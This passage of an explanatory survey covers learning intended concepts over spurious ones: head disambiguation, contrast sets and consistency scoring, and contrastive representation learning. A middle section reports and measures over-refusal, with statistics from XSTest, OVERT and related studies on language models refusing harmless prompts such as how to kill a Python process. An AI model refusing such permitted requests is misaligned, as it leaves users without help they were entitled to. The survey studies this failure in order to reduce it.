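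DivDis has also worked on data that had not been altered to create a perfect correlation. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports that DivDis recognised tumours with 90.4% accuracy in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training labels, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. By default, though, DivDis also uses 16 labels from the new setting to choose between its heads.

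### Choosing among the rules

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how strongly the heads disagree, gets labels for the top few, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. On the collages of digits and vehicles, one label was enough. On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without exceptions, DivDis did better with four labels than ordinary training or DFR did with 128, although those methods did not have the unlabelled data.

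Labels on random inputs are less efficient. At a mix rate of 10%, 16 random inputs have an 18.5% chance (0.9^16) of including none on which the two concepts disagree. However, a developer can collect these labels before training.

One label can also give false confidence. If two heads disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them has to be right, so a single label will always match one head's answer, even if neither head has learned the intended concept. With more labels, a head that is right in only about half of the disputed cases probably hasn't learned that concept.

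A person can sometimes choose between the heads without labelling any new examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* used heat maps to show which part of an image affects each head. On the collages, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the task was about vehicles could pick the second head.

Armstrong and colleagues used a similar choice in CoinRun. Their agent recorded images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and an early version of ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each and chose the coin. After further training on that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard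 agent. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved, but they report this result for only one game and don't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels.

### Asking the teacher what the examples meant

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses the term "inductive ambiguity" for cases where the person who supplied the examples could plausibly have meant more than one concept. A good learner would notice the ambiguity and ask that person which concept they meant, since the training data do not contain the answer.

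Asking the user about borderline cases can refine the boundary of the wrong concept. Suppose a tank detector has learned to recognise bright pictures. To find its brightness threshold, it could show its user random pixels at various levels of brightness. The user, who doesn't know that brightness is being tested, says that none of them are tanks, and the detector raises its threshold. A better question would contrast a tank on a dark day with an empty forest on a bright one.

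Arbital suggests several ways to find such questions. A learner could look for something that the positive examples share but its current rule leaves out, perhaps by generating new examples from the rule and checking whether they differ from the real ones. It could also block the concept it has already learned and see whether it can learn another. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE are closest to this last idea, but they need unlabelled inputs on which the concepts disagree.

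In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tried this on a reconstruction of the tank story. They trained an image classifier on tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to use brightness. Their method then produced a second classifier, using unlabelled images in which tanks and brightness were less strongly linked. They displayed the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most, which made it clear that the second classifier was detecting tanks. The post gives no accuracy figures.

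They call the general aim concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned in one setting to a new setting in the way people intend. Armstrong calls the underlying difficulty model splintering, which happens when conditions change so much that definitions stop working.

All of these proposals work best when the teacher already knows the answer. Daniels and colleagues define the intended concept as a function that labels every possible input, so on each disputed input, one head is right and the other is wrong. But suppose an army has only ever thought about real tanks, and its detector finds a plywood decoy. "Looks like a tank" and "is an armoured vehicle" both fit the training photographs, and the army may not have settled which it meant. In that case, whoever labels the decoy would be making a new decision rather than reporting an earlier one. Two officers may label it differently,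 and the same officer's label may depend on which pictures come first.

More labels can record such decisions but can't show that they were correct. A detector could instead raise the alarm only when both rules output "tank", but someone would still have to decide that missing a decoy is better than a false alarm. Averaging the candidates, as in CoinRun, also requires a decision, because each candidate must be given a weight. If the method produced a third candidate that was nearly a copy of the first, the average would shift towards that rule without any new evidence about what people want.

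## Tests close to the boundary of a concept

Suppose the army decides that a plywood decoy does not count as a tank. To test whether its detector excludes decoys, the army needs pictures of tanks and decoys that are otherwise alike. An ordinary test set contains few such pictures, so a detector can score well on it without having learned to tell the two apart.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) that the people who build a dataset should also edit some of its test items by hand. A contrast set consists of a test item and small edits of it, most of which change the correct label. The edits resemble Winston's near misses, but are used to test a learner rather than teach it.

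In one of their ten datasets, a model sees two photographs and must judge whether a sentence about them is true. One true sentence describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face. An editor can make it false by changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three", or by swapping one of the photographs.

Formally, a contrast set for an item x is a sample of pairs (x′, y′) with d(x, x′) < ε, where y′ is the correct label of x′, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is small. For text, Gardner and colleagues let experts judge the distance instead of computing it. Their procedure has three steps:

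1. List the abilities that the dataset is meant to test, such as counting or putting events in order.
2. Draw items from the ordinary test set.
3. Change each item in ways that call on the listed abilities, and label the result.

The editors should not look at a model's answers while editing, because the test set would then reflect that model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them took between 17 and 50 hours. Edits that required a new grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each.

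### Why consistency falls faster than accuracy

Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. If the concept is "square" and every set contains a red square and a red circle, the rule "red" gets half of the items right, but its consistency is zero because it gets the circle wrong in every set.

With four items per set and 90% accuracy on each item, consistency would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if errors were independent. Without that assumption, it can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if no set contains more than one error, because 40% of the sets then contain an error, and 90% if errors always come four to a set, because only 10% of the sets then do.

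The items in a set share most of their content, so errors on them are not independent, as the results from 2020 show. The last column below gives the consistency that independent errors would produce. It is approximate because it uses the average number of edits per set.

| Task | Edits per set | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, edits | Consistency | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 1 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79% |
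| Sentences about two photographs (NLVR2) | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% | 27% |
| Order of events (MATRES) | 1.7 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% | 34% |
| Attaching a phrase (UD English) | 1 | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 30% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | 17% |

On BoolQ, errors clustered. This would happen if the model misread some passages and then got most of the questions about them wrong.

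Gardner and colleagues used UD English to test whether a program could decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase belongs to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", it belongs to "spaghetti". When the program got one sentence of a pair wrong, it was more likely to get the other right, as happens when a program always attaches the phrase to the same word. The researchers conclude that the program was almost always unable to change its answer when the phrase changed, although it scored 95.7% on a standard test of grammatical analysis.

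Newer models also favour some options whether or not they are correct. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can predict which neural network design or training method will perform best, using pairs of questions in which a change of dataset reverses the answer. The models picked the more familiar candidate about as often in both questions of a pair, although it could be right in only one.

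To check whether the edited items were harder than the originals, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their accuracy was 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so difficulty explains little of the model's 9.6-point drop there. It may explain more on Quoref, a reading task, where the researchers' score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1.

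### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses the same all-or-nothing scoring on 350 families of logic questions, each with a base question and four rewrites. One rewrite usually reverses the correct answer and the other three preserve it, so the test partly measures whether a model ignores changes that don't affect the answer.

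| Model | Base questions right | Whole families right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The two GPT-5.4 models do equally well on the base questions but differ by 26 points on families. Going by its percentages, GPT-5.4-mini gave just one wrong answer in most of the families it failed. It had little trouble with changes of wording, but often failed when a rewrite turned "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

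More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 86.6%. GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations. However, it fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250.

Scores of this kind are comparable only between sets of the same size. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) includes a visual test that groups questions into sets of eight. GPT-5.5 got 88.1% of the individual questions right. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right in 36% of the sets. A model that guesses between two answers would do so in 0.4%.

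### "Harmful request" as a concept

Developers train language models to refuse some requests and answer others, so the models must learn the concept "harmful request". Words such as "kill" probably occur mostly in training requests marked for refusal, which makes them spurious features. But someone who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" only wants to stop a running program. Refusing such a harmless request is called over-refusal.

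Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. There are 25 of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. They then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe prompts, for instance by replacing "a Python process" with "a person". (In four of the types, one unsafe prompt serves as the contrast to two safe ones.)

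The responses were labelled by hand. Some of the models had a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.

| Model (2023) | Safe prompts, full refusal | Safe prompts, partial refusal | Unsafe prompts, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64.0% |
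| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that mentioned violence or crime in a safe context such as a game. Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned crude rules in which a word like "killing" triggers a refusal. They could not check this because the training data are not public.

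Llama 2 would rank first if only the unsafe prompts were tested, and Mistral 7B would rank first if only the safe prompts were. Counting a pair as correct only if the model answers the safe prompt and refuses the unsafe one would avoid this problem, because a model that refuses everything or answers everything would score zero.

### More caution or a better boundary

A change that reduces one kind of error often just makes the model more cautious about everything. The safety prompt for Mistral 7B did this to some extent, since the model refused more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones.

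The same thing can happen far from questions of harm. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave language models mechanics problems in pairs, one flawed and one valid. In one family of 18 pairs, a different prompt led GPT-6-Luna to reject 11 of the flawed problems instead of 10. It also led the model to flag 13 of the valid problems as flawed, up from 3. (With so few pairs and so many comparisons, this increase narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.)

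*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared five image generators on 1,800 benign prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. DALL-E 3 on the ChatGPT website refused 88% of the benign prompts in a category about private individuals. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost nothing. One would expect this if the systems differed mainly in how cautious they are and much less in how well they tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

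Some recent language models do much better than Llama 2 did on XSTest. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, refused 2.0% of the safe prompts. They used another model to recognise refusals, so the figure is only roughly comparable with the hand-labelled ones from 2023. Qwen3-8B also gave unsafe responses to about 26% of the harmful prompts on three other benchmarks, so its low refusal rate doesn't show that it has a good boundary between safe and harmful prompts.

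### Over-refused prompts inside a model

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, looked at where prompts that models often wrongly refuse fall in the models' internal representations. They took the last layer's embedding of each prompt's last word fragment and reduced it to two dimensions. Benign and harmful prompts formed separate clusters, and the wrongly refused prompts tended to lie near the border between them.

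This finding partly follows from where the values were measured. The last layer's values at that point determine how the response begins, so prompts that lead to a refusal should have similar values there whether or not they are harmful. The finding would be more informative if it came from an earlier layer.

The geometry is still useful for finding test prompts. Pan and colleagues computed the direction from the average harmful prompt to the average over-refused one. They then ranked new benign prompts by how closely the direction from a harmful reference point to each prompt matched it. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 6.0% of the English prompts before this selection and 61.3% of the selected ones. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 5.2% and 8.8%.

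Training on the selected prompts only slightly reduced refusals on a separate set of hard benign prompts, from 76.5% to 73.8% for Llama 2 and from 52.3% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5. Training on benign prompts chosen without the geometry reduced refusals by about half as much. These figures cover only benign prompts, so they don't measure whether the models also became more willing to answer harmful ones.

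### Training on pairs

López-Ávila and colleagues measured both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. Training it only to refuse made it refuse too broadly. In one version, refusals of manipulative political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

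The repair used pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ in what the user wants. A generator turned each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 of the benign counterparts to a training set of about 32,000 harmful prompts. They trained the model to refuse the harmful prompts and penalised it for answering the benign ones differently from the original model.

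They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs:

| | Without benign counterparts | With benign counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
| Harmful prompts not refused | 8.12% (125) | 12.28% (189) |

The model made 443 fewer errors on benign prompts and 64 more on harmful ones. The share of pairs with both sides right must also have risen, whether or not the errors fell in the same pairs. It was at most 67% before, because the model answered only 67% of the benign prompts, and at least 84% afterwards, because the two error rates add up to about 16%. The boundary therefore improved, although a developer who considers one missed harmful request as bad as ten wrongful refusals would still prefer the earlier version of the model.

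The evidence comes from one topic and, in this comparison, one small model. The same generator wrote the training and test pairs, although the test pairs started from an older collection of prompts. Some of the gain may therefore arise because the model recognises how the generator phrases benign requests, as may have happened with the edited film reviews used for training.

### Faulty edits and disputed labels

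A test can have the same flaw if its edits follow a pattern, as has happened with benchmarks of edited captions, which a later section covers. Gardner and colleagues reply that models should not train on contrast sets, since a model that has never seen the editors' habits has less chance to exploit them. This works only if the test stays out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee once the test is public.

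Edits can also be wrong. Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the label, because a program that can move an item across the boundary must already be able to locate the boundary. Current models often cannot do this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested six language models on making minimal edits that would change the answer to clinical questions, and only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 385 of the failures the answer stayed the same, and in 175 the edit changed too much. It is therefore still worth having a person check each edit.

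Human checkers do not always agree. XSTest's annotators agreed on whether a response was a refusal in 93.8% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the model. Röttger and colleagues mostly avoided the separate question of whether a prompt is harmful by writing prompts that were meant to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the hardest cases. They still concede that a developer might reasonably refuse to explain how to stage a massacre for a TV show, because users could otherwise disguise real requests as fiction.

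Disagreements between annotators add up across a set, as errors do. If a second annotator accepts each label 90% of the time, independently, she accepts all four labels in only 66% of sets. A model with a consistency of 66% might then be doing as well as she is. Human annotators confirmed more than 92% of the labels in each category of OVERT's benign prompts, so if a model refuses a few per cent of these prompts, people might also call most of the refused ones harmful.

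Testers can write down a policy first and ask annotators only whether a request breaks it. López-Ávila and colleagues treat the boundary as a choice for whoever deploys the model, and Cheng and colleagues show that their method can generate test prompts to suit different policies. Policies have unclear cases too, but testers can report separately the items that annotators still disagree on, instead of counting every departure from the majority as an error.

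### Inputs far from the edits

A contrast set covers only the neighbourhood of its original item. A model that handles every edit of a red square correctly may still fail on a green triangle. Gardner and colleagues accept this and say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that the model has the boundary wrong at some point, but not that it has the boundary right, even nearby. They say that every finite test has this limit. They also draw the original items from an ordinary test set, which spreads the neighbourhoods over the kinds of input in the dataset.

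Tests close to the boundary of a concept don't show how a model handles other kinds of input. Of the benign prompts that Pan and colleagues selected, one Llama 2 model refused 61% in English, 16% in Japanese and 1% in Italian. The prompts were not translations of one another, so part of the difference may come from the prompts themselves. But the English results were clearly a poor guide to how often this model would refuse harmless requests in Italian, and a developer with Italian users would need to write test pairs in Italian.

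## Training representations by comparing matches with non-matches

The learners described so far train on inputs that are each labelled as falling under the concept or not. Contrastive learning instead trains a network on comparisons between inputs. The network learns an embedding that places matching inputs close together and non-matching inputs far apart, and a developer can later train a small classifier on that embedding to recognise a concept. The comparisons therefore affect which concepts the classifier can learn, often before anyone has chosen a concept.

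### Anchors, matches and non-matches

Each comparison starts from one input, called the anchor. A match is an input the network should place near the anchor, and a non-match is one it should place further away. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains that the non-matches prevent collapse, in which the network gives every input the same embedding. If training only pulled matches together, that useless embedding would get a perfect score.

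Researchers commonly make matches in two ways. The first is to alter one image twice, for example by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours. The two altered versions, called views, match each other, and views of other images are non-matches. This needs no labels, so it is called self-supervised learning. The second is to treat any two inputs with the same label as a match.

Researchers usually call matches "positives" and non-matches "negatives", but these terms describe pairs of inputs, whereas a positive or negative example of a concept is a single input. Suppose the concept is "square". In self-supervised training, photographs of two different red squares are a non-match, although both are positive examples of "square". When labels determine the matches, the two meanings are closer because two squares match. Two circles also match, however, even though both are negative examples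 of "square".

### The InfoNCE loss

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced a loss called InfoNCE, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes as widely used. It turns each comparison into a multiple-choice question about which of several candidates is the anchor's match. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to its match and s₁, s₂ and so on are its similarities to the non-matches, the loss is

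L = −ln[ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ],

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the network gives to the correct candidate.

Suppose the match has a similarity of 0.9, two non-matches have similarities of 0.7 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 9, 7 and 1, whose exponentials are about 8103, 1097 and 2.7. The match therefore gets a probability of 8103/9202, or about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13.

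*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gradient pushes each non-match away from the anchor in proportion to the probability that the network gives it. In this example, the two non-matches have probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.0003, so the gradient pushes the closer one about 400 times as hard (e⁶ ≈ 403). A non-match that closely resembles the match is called a hard negative, and at this temperature hard negatives provide almost all of the push.

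The temperature controls how strong this concentration is. For the same three similarities:

| Temperature | Probability of the match | Loss | Weight of the closer non-match relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | about 163,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.13 | about 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.8 |

A developer can also make the comparisons harder by choosing non-matches that the network already places near the anchor. But without labels, some of those will be other examples of the same concept, like the second red square, and training will push them away from the anchor too.

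### Which features survive

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* also derives the ideal score for a candidate, which is proportional to how many times more common the candidate is among the anchor's matches than among inputs in general.

Suppose that half of the training images show squares and half show circles, and that the developer gives every view a random colour. Among the matches of a red square, squares of each colour are twice as common as among all views, and circles never occur. The ideal score therefore depends on shape, not colour. If every training image showed a square, shape wouldn't help either, because squares would be equally common among matches and non-matches. A feature is useful only if the views of an image share it and it varies between images.

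The developer's choice of alterations therefore provides some of the information that labels provide in other methods. Recolouring the views trains the network to ignore colour, which helps if the later concept is "square" but hurts if it is "red".

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, made this precise for a related training objective that has no non-matches. It prevents collapse by requiring the numbers in the embedding to be uncorrelated and to vary equally. They proved that the best embedding with r numbers keeps the r properties of the input that are most stable from one view to the other. If a feature has two equally common values and each view independently flips it with probability q, its stability, measured as the correlation between views, is (1 − 2q)². Stability is 1 for a feature that the alterations never change, 0.64 for one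 that they flip 10% of the time, and 0 for a colour chosen at random for each view, so an embedding with only one number would keep the first feature.

### Feature suppression

An embedding may leave out a feature even if matches share it and it varies between images. For example, if colour is enough to pick out the match, the encoder (the network that produces the embedding) may learn colour and ignore shape. Robinson and colleagues proved that InfoNCE allows this, which is called feature suppression. With a very large number of non-matches, the loss splits into two parts. One is lowest when matches have identical embeddings, and the other is lowest when the embeddings of different images are spread evenly in all directions. If colours vary evenly enough, an encoder can minimise both parts using colour alone. Another encoder can do the same with shape. Both encoders then have the lowest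 possible loss, much as "red" and "square" can both fit the same labelled examples.

The proof assumes idealised features that vary continuously, and it doesn't determine which encoder will result from training. To see what happens in practice, Robinson and colleagues used Trifeature, a dataset in which each image has one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They trained 33 encoders with different settings and measured how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from the embeddings. A lower InfoNCE loss tended to go with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit, those with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising the digit and worse at recognising the object in the photograph. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore be a bad way to get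 one that recognises objects.

Harder comparisons changed which features the encoders learned but didn't stop them from suppressing others. The encoders represented colour well, but shape and texture badly, when the temperature was high or the non-matches were easy. Lowering the temperature or using hard non-matches made them represent shape and texture well but colour worse.

A second theorem explains this trade-off. If the anchor, the match and all the non-matches have the same colour, colour can't help to identify the match, and every encoder that minimises the loss ignores it. For a network that relies on colour, the hardest non-matches are those with the same colour as the anchor. Concentrating on them during training pushes the network towards shape, but it also means that representing colour no longer helps to reduce the loss. That would be fine for learning the single concept "square",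 where the learner needs near misses of the same colour. But developers often want to use one embedding for many concepts, some of which may depend on colour.

To repair this, Robinson and colleagues use implicit feature modification, which subtracts a small number ε from the match's similarity and adds ε to each non-match's similarity. The network trains on the average of the original loss and this modified one. With ε = 0.1, the similarities in the earlier example become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of the match falls from 0.88 to 0.50, so the modified loss is 0.69, compared with 0.13 for the original.

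They interpret this as removing from the embeddings the features that the network already uses, so that it has to find others. Another, simpler explanation is that the gradient stays large for longer, which gives features that are slower to learn more time to develop. The gradient stays large because the total probability given to non-matches rises from 0.12 to 0.50, although the closer non-match still has about 400 times the weight of the other, since ε is the same for both.

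On Trifeature, the method improved the recovery of all three features at each of the three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with the best value of ε. In a study of lung disease, the embeddings explained 61.5% of the variation in one breathing measure, up from 56.6%, but some of the other improvements were not statistically significant.

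Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, identify two other causes of suppression. The first is an embedding too small to hold all the features. They prove that, in a linear model, the lowest-loss solution with the smallest weights then keeps only the features that vary most between images. They connect this to simplicity bias, because gradient descent often favours such solutions.

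Their experiments added random bits to each image as an irrelevant feature. One bit can rule out about half of the non-matches, and 15 bits can rule out nearly all. On photographs from CIFAR-100 with one random bit, increasing the network's width setting from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on 20 broad classes from 23.5% to 57.4%. A wider network has a larger embedding, but it is also more powerful in other ways, so the larger embedding may not explain the whole gain.

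The second cause is alterations that leave an irrelevant feature intact while slightly changing the relevant ones. Xue and colleagues proved that such alterations can suppress the relevant features however large the embedding is, and a larger embedding did not solve the problem for images of handwritten digits with 15 random bits. Developers can remedy this by choosing alterations that disrupt the irrelevant feature, but they have to know what that feature is, as with most repairs for spurious features.

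### Using labels to choose the matches

Labels can tell the network which features matter more directly. In the supervised contrastive loss, two inputs match whenever they have the same label. Khosla and colleagues introduced a version of this loss in 2020. Xue and colleagues analyse a simpler version that has no temperature:

L = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))².

f(x) is the embedding of x, and the dot means multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results. The input x⁺ is a random match for x, and x⁻ is a random input from the whole training set. Labels change only the first average. Without labels, x and x⁺ are views of the same image, but with labels, x⁺ can be a view of any image in the same class.

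Suppose half of the images show dogs and half show cats. The network gives every dog the embedding (√2, 0, 0) and every cat the embedding (0, √2, 0). The loss is then −2, with or without labels. If half of the dogs are fluffy, the network could also set the third number to 1 for fluffy dogs and −1 for other dogs. Without labels, this lowers the loss to −2.75, because different dogs become easier to tell apart. With labels, it raises the loss to −1.75, because all dogs are supposed to match and the supervised loss penalises distinctions within a class.

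### Class collapse

Class collapse occurs when the network loses these distinctions completely. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings could still tell dogs from cats, but no classifier trained on them could tell fluffy dogs from other dogs. This does no harm unless someone later needs the same embeddings to recognise fluffy dogs.

Every solution with the lowest loss gives all training images in a class the same embedding, but Xue and colleagues proved that this class collapse need not carry over to new images. In their linear model, some of these solutions still separate the subclasses of new images almost perfectly. They use the random noise in the training images to cancel out the subclass feature, and this cancellation fails on new images because their noise is different. The lowest-loss solution with the smallest weights does collapse on new images. The loss alone therefore does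 not explain such collapse, because which of these solutions a network reaches depends on the training procedure.

Xue and colleagues proved that their linear model, trained by gradient descent, learns the subclass feature early in training if the feature's average value is far enough from zero. This happens because gradient descent first strengthens the direction in which the class averages are largest, and such a feature contributes to that direction. They did not prove what happens next, but in their simulations the model later lost the feature and the subclasses collapsed together.

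Xue and colleagues found something similar when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only the labels for the 20 broad classes. They tested whether a linear classifier could recognise the 100 subclasses from the network's embeddings. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while broad-class accuracy did not fall. They report a subclass accuracy of 26.1% for supervised contrastive training. A classifier that always knew the broad class and guessed among its five subclasses would get 20%, so the embedding had kept little of the finer information.

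They suspect, but have not proved, that simplicity bias causes this loss. Stopping training early would preserve more of the subclasses but somewhat reduce accuracy on the broad classes.

Another option is to train on a weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses. The supervised part rewards features that the class labels depend on, and the unsupervised part rewards features that distinguish images within a class. With 80% of the weight on the supervised loss, subclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 26.1% to 41.4%. On the version with one random bit, where both suppression and collapse can occur, the results were:

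| Training loss | Accuracy on 20 broad classes | Accuracy on 100 subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Supervised | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Weighted sum | 63.9% | 35.7% |

The weighted sum did best on both measures, but it beat the better of the other two losses by less than three points each time.

### Concepts absent from training

An embedding is most useful if it also helps with concepts it wasn't trained on. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a benchmark for this called ImageNet-CoG. It tests networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with 5,000 other concepts, grouped into five levels by their distance from the training classes.

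The distance comes from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of concepts. The similarity of two concepts a and b is

2 × IC(c) / (IC(a) + IC(b)),

where c is the most specific category that contains both. IC(c), the information content of c, is −ln of the share of all concepts that fall under c. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts, of which 10 are breeds of cat and 500 are animals. Two cat breeds then have a similarity of 0.67, while a cat breed and a dog breed whose closest shared category is "animal" have a similarity of 0.10. The benchmark ranks each new concept by its similarity to the closest training class.

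The network itself stays fixed during the test. For each level, Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's embeddings of labelled images and measured its accuracy on 50 other images per concept. They compared 31 models, including these six, which all use the ResNet-50 architecture:

| Training method | Training classes | Nearest new concepts (level 1) | Distant new concepts (level 4) | Level 4, one labelled image per concept |
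|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 75.8% | 67.9% | 58.1% | 15.1% |
| CutMix (supervised, with mixed images and labels) | 78.3% | 64.8% | 52.9% | 14.6% |
| SimCLR-v2 (contrastive) | 70.5% | 68.2% | 58.9% | 11.0% |
| MoCo-v2 (contrastive) | 70.1% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 11.6% |
| MoCHi (MoCo-v2 with harder non-matches) | 69.9% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 11.4% |
| DINO (self-supervised clustering) | 74.8% | 71.1% | 62.6% | 13.6% |

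Accuracy fell with distance for every model, partly because the fixed embeddings were less informative about more distant concepts. When the researchers retrained a whole network on each level, its advantage over those embeddings grew with distance, so the greater difficulty of recognising distant concepts could not fully explain the drop.

Sariyildiz and colleagues' conclusion that self-supervised models excel at generalising to new concepts holds for DINO, but the two standard contrastive methods, SimCLR-v2 and MoCo-v2, only roughly matched ordinary supervised training on distant concepts. They lost less accuracy between the training classes and level 4, but they started about five points lower. They also did worse when labelled images were scarce. On level 4, SimCLR-v2 needed about 128 labelled images per concept to catch up with supervised training.

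CutMix did better than ordinary supervised training on the training classes but worse on all the new ones. One would expect this if fitting the training labels more closely removes other information from the embedding, as in class collapse, although CutMix is not a contrastive method. MoCHi also did slightly worse than MoCo-v2 on new concepts, which is consistent with the trade-off from hard negatives. But the researchers used networks that other teams had released, and these networks may differ in more than the non-matches they were trained with.

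These models are now old, and more recent studies are narrower. *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) examines training in which a match can be two different images with the same kind of content, instead of two views of one image. Contrastive methods, which use non-matches, gained more from such pairs than methods that don't use them. The study leaves transfer to completely unseen classes for future work.

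Luthra and colleagues tested whether embeddings contain information about 40 attributes of celebrity photographs that the encoders had not learned from labels. Their measure, B, is the share of the variation in a yes-or-no label that a linear function of the embedding can predict. B was close to 1 for the best attributes, but its average over all 40 was lower. Attributes with a higher B were also easier to learn from a few labelled examples. This is expected, because B measures how well a linear classifier could do with unlimited examples.

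For their more informative result, the researchers used unlabelled pairs of altered images to estimate which properties each embedding kept most stable between views. For encoders trained on ImageNet, a limited number of these properties gave almost the same B as the full embedding, with a median difference below 0.05. So the information that a linear classifier could use was mostly in the stable properties, as the theory predicts. However, none of these encoders was trained with InfoNCE, so the result may not hold for methods that push non-matches apart. A developer also still needs labelled examples of an attribute to find out whether the stable properties include it.

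## Near-miss captions in models that match images with text

In contrastive training, a caption can serve as an image's match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained this way on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's separate encoders for images and text produce embeddings of the same kind, so the cosine between an image's embedding and a caption's measures how well the two fit. A user can classify a photograph without any labelled examples by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".

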